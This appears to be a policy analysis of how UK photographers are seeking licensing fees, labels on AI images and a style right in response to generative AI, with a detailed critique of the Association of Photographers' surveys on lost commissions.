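Doran thinks collecting societies should negotiate for individual photographers, though she has seen technology companies reject an earlier licensing project, the Copyright Hub. The project came out of the Hargreaves review of intellectual property, which the government commissioned and which was published in 2011, and it aimed to simplify licensing. Doran told the committee that one of the main reasons it failed was that large technology companies refused to adopt its proposed watermark, which picture libraries had endorsed. Tom Kiehl of UK Music also recalled the project stalling,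 but didn't say why. Doran chaired the picture libraries' trade body from 2014, so she was well placed to know, but she was also on one side of the dispute.

Lord Knight asked Doran whether the collecting societies had been too slow to respond to AI. She said they had been discussing it with the AOP from the start, but that "the doors are not opening". Selhi's evidence supports her. DACS had approached almost every company that makes image generators, and many replied that they would wait for the government's decision on copyright. None wanted to pay for DACS's own library of about 200,000 pictures.

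But the societies weren't fully ready either. In December 2025 the Copyright Licensing Agency was preparing a licence for training generative AI that covered only text. DACS and PICSEL had not joined because the same picture might appear in a book, a magazine and a website, and they couldn't tell which copy a developer had used. Collecting societies also tend to hold permissions but not the picture files that developers want. Large libraries can supply both, which helps explain why Getty has signed deals with Perplexity and, in June 2026, with OpenAI. The OpenAI deal covers the display of Getty's pictures, and Gould (2026), in *Why is the world’s largest image library partnering with OpenAI?*, says it raises questions about the fair treatment of artists.

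Lord Knight then asked how anyone would work out what to pay the "long tail" of small creators. Doran answered that collecting societies are used to this kind of complexity, and that technology companies such as Vermillio and OpenOrigins say they can match AI outputs to original works. Such tools may identify close copies, but most generated pictures draw on patterns from a vast number of photographs, so payment could not be limited to a few people.

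A society could avoid this problem by sharing out a fixed sum, much as it does with photocopying fees, but the shares could be very small. Suppose a developer paid £100 million a year for a collection of 5 billion pictures, the size of the one behind Stable Diffusion. Equal shares would be 2p per picture, or £220 a year for a photographer with 11,000 images online. For payments to approach a living wage, Doran would need a much larger fund, or a formula that paid professionals far more than amateurs.

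Doran also faces reluctance among AOP members, many of whom don't want to license their work for AI at all. She sympathises, since developers have already taken so much without paying. In a DACS survey of 1,000 artists, though, 84 per cent said they would license their work if they were paid. A society can sell only the rights its members give it, so it would have less to offer if photographers held back. The alternative is compulsory licensing. In December 2025 the Indian government published a proposal under which developers would pay a set royalty and creators could not opt out. That would provide the recurring payments Doran wants, but without the consent she puts first.

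### Labels on AI pictures

Doran wants the law to require AI services to label the pictures they generate. She again uses the comparison with food, arguing that manufacturers have to label what they sell.

The main voluntary system is C2PA, a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. It attaches a signed record of a picture's origin and edits to the file. Doran told the Lords that C2PA "does not have any teeth", because companies can sign up without using it to label their outputs. She thought that only one social media platform showed the information to users. That was probably too low, since TikTok and LinkedIn had both started using the standard in 2024. But her main criticism is fair, because nothing in UK law makes companies use C2PA, and people can remove the record by taking a screenshot. She also objects that photographers would have to process thousands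 of their own pictures to prove they were real, when AI companies could label the artificial ones.

It is difficult to decide what counts as an AI picture. Lord Knight asked where the tipping point lies between a human work made with AI assistance and an AI work checked by a human. Doran's members use AI editing tools, so a broad labelling rule could require the same label for their retouched photographs as for entirely AI-generated pictures. A narrow rule could miss a generated scene with a real product pasted into it.

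Labels would also do little directly for photographers' incomes, because an advertiser who chooses a generator over a photographer already knows that the picture is artificial. Rosati suggested to the committee that labels could have an indirect benefit by helping creators prove that an output derives from their work.

The government found that many services already include labelling technology and decided to keep watching what other countries do, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). It also promised a taskforce on labelling, SCL reported.

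### A right over style

Doran's most ambitious demand is for a new personality right that would protect a photographer's recognisable style. She told the committee about a member who lost a commissioned shoot to generative AI and was then asked which prompts would best capture their style. Copyright protects particular photographs, and Ashfords' *AI, copyright and digital replicas* explains that outputs "in the style of" someone often fall outside it.

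She would build the new right on passing off, the law against trading on another person's reputation. To win a passing-off case, a business has to show that it has a reputation with customers, that someone misled those customers into connecting other goods with it, and that this caused damage. A well-known photographer might succeed against a company that sold AI pictures under her name. But an advertiser that uses a generator to imitate her lighting and composition, without mentioning her, has misled nobody. The right Doran wants would have to cover imitation without deception, a major change to the law.

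Lord Knight objected that copyright had never covered style, and that protecting it would cause problems for satire "and a bunch of other things". Doran replied that the law could include exceptions, such as for news reporting and personal use. Exceptions could protect satirists but not other photographers, who learn from each other and often share techniques, subjects and fashions. If the right applied to everyone, AOP members could end up suing one another. A narrower rule might stop AI services from accepting living photographers' names as prompts. That would deal with the most obvious imitation, though users could still describe the style in other words.

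Ministers have shown some sympathy. Lisa Nandy, then culture secretary, told the committee in January 2026 that the law did not sufficiently protect a creator's "essence", including voice and style. According to Osborne Clarke's *Opted out* (2026), the consultation on digital replicas that the UK government promised for the summer would also consider a new personality right. On 1 September, days after a group of actors called for protection against voice cloning, ministers were still saying they would consult (Figueiredo, *UK govt to consult on AI digital replicas*, 2026).

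Even a successful consultation might not give Doran what she wants. The Danish plan that Lord Knight raised with her panel would protect people's faces, bodies and voices. A similar law in Britain would stop a company from faking a photographer's face, but not from copying the look of her photographs.

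## What the AOP's surveys show about lost work

Doran's economic case is based on three surveys in which the Association of Photographers (AOP) asked its members whether they had lost commissions to generative AI. She is open about using them for lobbying, and The Freelance quotes her saying that the AOP does them "so we can push it back on government". Surveys done for lobbying can still be accurate. These are good evidence that some photographers are losing work, but the sums of money they report are much less reliable.

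### What members reported

| Survey | Respondents who had lost commissions to generative AI | Average reported loss | Average multiplied by 3,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 30% | – | – |
| January or February 2025 | 58% | £14,400 | £43.2 million |
| January 2026 | 58% | £34,900 | £104.7 million |

In her *British Journal of Photography* article, Doran wrote that the share losing work had "increased in five months by 21 per cent" between the first two surveys. But her own figures show a rise from 30 to 58 per cent, which is 28 percentage points, or nearly a doubling, as she later described it to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The 21 per cent may have come from another result in the same survey, because she also told the committee that respondents' average turnover had risen by 21 per cent in two years.

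Some of the jump probably reflects who replied. The AOP ran the second survey during the government's copyright consultation, when the association was urging members to respond. Photographers who had lost work had a particular reason to take part.

In January 2026 the AOP also asked members what they wanted. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI*, the photography blog PhotoWorkout's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to AI* and Digital Camera World's *Generative AI could hollow out the photo industry within five years* give these results:

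- 100 per cent wanted AI companies to be transparent about training on their work.
- 98.4 per cent wanted compensation for past infringements.
- 96.1 per cent wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated pictures.
- 94.6 per cent knew that people could use AI to copy their style.
- 94 per cent wanted a personality right.
- 89.9 per cent would not license their pictures for AI training.
- 86.8 per cent said they could not feasibly opt out for all their works everywhere.
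- 85.3 per cent wanted opt-in to be the default.
- 70.5 per cent said AI outputs should not get the same copyright protection as human work.

These answers support Doran's claim to speak for her members. People know their own opinions, and if the members were divided on transparency, even a survey that drew mainly the angriest of them would probably have found a few dissenters.

The refusal to license is harder to interpret, since most artists in the DACS survey were willing to license their work if they were paid. Doran says her members want compensation for past use before they will consider licensing. If so, many of the 89.9 per cent are refusing because they haven't been paid for past use, and some might change their minds after a settlement.

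### How many people replied

PetaPixel reports that 20 per cent of about 3,000 members replied in 2026, which would be about 600 people. Other published figures suggest that the real number was about 130.

The best evidence comes from a question about how many commissioned pictures members license. According to the blog PhotoWorkout, the total fell from 1.8 million in 2025 to 628,000 in 2026, and the average per person fell from 10,500 to 4,800. The totals must cover only the people who answered, and dividing each total by its average gives about 171 people in 2025 and 131 in 2026. PhotoWorkout treats the totals as covering the whole membership, but 3,000 members licensing 4,800 pictures each would license 14.4 million.

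The opinion results fit this. The smallest group that could produce all seven percentages with a decimal point is 129 people. For example, 127 out of 129 is 98.4 per cent, and 110 out of 129 is 85.3 per cent. A group of 613 could produce them too, so the percentages alone don't rule out 600 replies. But 129 is very close to the number the licensing figures imply.

The figure of 600 may be an honest mistake. The Association of Photographers counts students, photographic assistants, agents, affiliated businesses and university courses among its 3,000 members. If it sent the survey only to about 650 working photographers, 130 replies would be 20 per cent of them, and reporters could have reached 600 by applying that percentage to all 3,000 members. This explanation is a guess.

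The fall in the number of replies also exaggerates two of the headline results. The AOP reported a 65 per cent fall in licensed pictures, from 1.8 million to 628,000, but fewer people contributed to the second total, and the drop per person was 54 per cent. The AOP also reported a 46 per cent fall in the pictures on members' websites, which it put down mainly to fear of scraping. The averages in Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work* fell 36 per cent, from 14,000 to 9,000. Both drops are still large, but photographers' archives vary so much in size that a few people with huge collections could move the average a long way by replying one year and not the next.

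With only about 130 replies, chance could easily account for small changes in opinion. Videomaker took a 5.8 per cent rise in members refusing to license, which is seven or eight people, as a sign that attitudes were hardening. The share who thought opting out was unfeasible seems to have moved the other way, from over 90 per cent in PoliticsHome's *UK’s Creative Industries Say Transparency Is Needed To Protect Jobs From AI* (2025) to 86.8 per cent.

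Even the 58 per cent figure for 2026 has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points, assuming a random sample. Members chose whether to reply, so the true share could be further off. An AOP statement has since described the early 2025 result as 58 per cent "of photographers affected", which applies the respondents' result to the whole profession.

### From 29 answers to £104.7 million

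The average reported loss rose by 142 per cent, from £14,400 to £34,900, as Digital Camera World correctly reported. In its press release of 30 January 2026, the AOP instead announced that members' income was "down by 142%", but income cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, and respondents' income had risen by 10 per cent. In a talk to freelance journalists a few days later, Doran correctly said that the amount of turnover lost had "more than doubled".

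The average loss of £34,900 seems to come from only 29 people. PetaPixel prints the total loss as "£1,012 million" but converts it to $1.4 million, so the figure must be £1.012 million, which is 29 times the average. If about 130 people replied and 58 per cent of them had lost work, about 75 had a loss to report, but most of them apparently didn't give a figure. Those with big losses may have been more willing to work one out.

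With only 29 answers, the average depends heavily on what each person counts as a loss. The member Doran quoted to the Lords had lost a production worth £100,000, of which about £20,000 was for photography. Entering the larger sum instead of the smaller one would raise the average by about £2,800. Five such answers would account for two-thirds of the increase since 2025. Both sums are also turnover, so they include expenses that a photographer avoids when a shoot is lost.

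The AOP calculated its total for 2025 by multiplying the average loss by 3,000. Doran gave it to the Lords as a "loss value transfer" of about £43 million, equivalent to £14,400 per photographer. The £104.7 million for 2026 comes from the same calculation, which assumes that every member lost the average amount, including students, agents and the 42 per cent of respondents who reported no lost work.

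Applying £34,900 only to 58 per cent of members would reduce the 2026 total to £60.7 million. Dividing the £1.012 million among all 129 likely respondents gives about £7,800 each, or £23.5 million across the membership. That may be too low, because it counts everyone who didn't give a figure as having lost nothing. But both estimates count students and agents as working photographers, so even £60.7 million is probably too high.

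The method gives implausible results when applied to the whole profession. If all 50,000 professional photographers in England and Wales each lost £34,900 a year, the total would be over £1.7 billion. The AOP values the whole UK photography industry at £2.4 billion, and warns only that AI could "hollow out" the industry within five years.

### How a photographer knows that AI took the job

Sometimes a client tells a photographer that a job may go, or has gone, to AI. That photographer then knows more than any economist about what happened to the job. Doran told The Freelance's audience that some members had been asked to pitch against an AI proposal. One of the members she described to the Lords lost a shoot to AI and was then asked for prompts.

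The cause is less clear in other cases, such as when a regular client stops calling. The client may be using an AI image generator, but it may also have cut its budget, hired somebody cheaper or bought stock pictures. Doran lists Brexit and Covid among the recent crises for creators. A photographer who has read a lot about AI could easily blame it for work lost for another reason.

The surveys may also undercount lost work, particularly among newer photographers who don't have regular clients whose absence they would notice. An advertiser that uses AI from the start never asks a photographer for a quote, so no photographer knows there was a job to lose.

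It is also unclear why incomes are rising while photographers are losing work. A photographer can lose one client to AI and still earn more overall, by earning more from other clients or raising prices. Photographers who have left the business are less likely to belong to the AOP or answer its surveys, which pushes up the average income of those who do.

But the average loss is too large to apply to everyone. A 10 per cent rise would bring the £105,000 turnover that Doran gave the Lords to £115,500. If a photographer with that turnover had also lost £34,900 to AI, their turnover without that loss would have been about £150,000, a rise of 43 per cent in one year. Few photographers can have been on course for such a rise, so a minority much more likely lost a lot while others lost little or nothing.

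### What other evidence there is

Similar surveys in other creative fields have found smaller effects. Doran's article reports that 32 per cent of illustrators had lost work to AI, with an average loss of £9,262, as had 36 per cent of translators. AOP members may really be worse affected than illustrators, because many work in advertising and design, where a client often needs an attractive picture rather than a record of a real event. The other surveys were also run by creators' own organisations, so they share many of the weaknesses of the AOP's surveys.

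Others have accepted the creators' account. The Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, calls the disruption "well established" and cites the "Brave New World?" report alongside its own finding that 39 per cent of novelists say AI has reduced their income. Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords committee, said that AI imitations "take employment and earning opportunities" from photographers and other creators, according to TVBEurope. The report uses the AOP's survey and Keeley's committee had heard from Doran, so neither statement independently confirms the AOP's figures.

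The UK government was more cautious in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, its impact assessment published on 18 March 2026, which put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option. The government accepted that freelancers could be at greater risk of losing work, but described the overall effect of AI on creative jobs as "currently unclear". It cited creators' reports that developers had scraped their work without consent, but did not estimate how many commissions creators had lost. It has commissioned more research, including on how creative businesses deal with AI licensing.

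The assessment contains some useful evidence from outside the creators' organisations. In official survey data from December 2025, 24 per cent of creative businesses were using AI to create visual content, compared with 12 per cent of all businesses. Many of Doran's members sell to creative businesses, so their clients are adopting these tools. The data doesn't show how often a generated picture replaced a commissioned one, and some of the businesses may be photographers themselves.

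American evidence gives a reason for doubt. Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* describes a study in the *Journal of Cultural Economics* that used national employment data and Gallup's surveys of workers. The study found little evidence so far that generative AI had broadly reduced artists' earnings. Its method is better for measuring the effect on a whole workforce because it doesn't depend on people choosing to answer a survey about AI. But an average across all artistic occupations could hide serious losses among advertising photographers, who are a small part of the total.

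Adobe (2026), which sells AI image tools, surveyed 1,433 American and British creatives as part of a study. It described the existing evidence as anecdotal and said there may be some truth both in the view that AI displaces creatives and in the view that it lets them do more.

There is very little other data on commissioned photography in Britain, so the AOP's surveys are useful despite their faults. The AOP could make them much stronger by surveying the same photographers every year, publishing how many people answered each question, giving the median loss as well as the average, and asking how members knew that AI had caused the loss.

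Better surveys still wouldn't show that stronger copyright would bring the work back. The UK government considered it highly uncertain how far changes to UK copyright law would affect AI's ability to replace human labour. A client can replace a photographer just as easily with a generator trained on licensed pictures, so photographers could be paid for the training and still lose commissions. Licence fees might make generators more expensive, but the government found that training data is currently a small part of the cost of developing AI.
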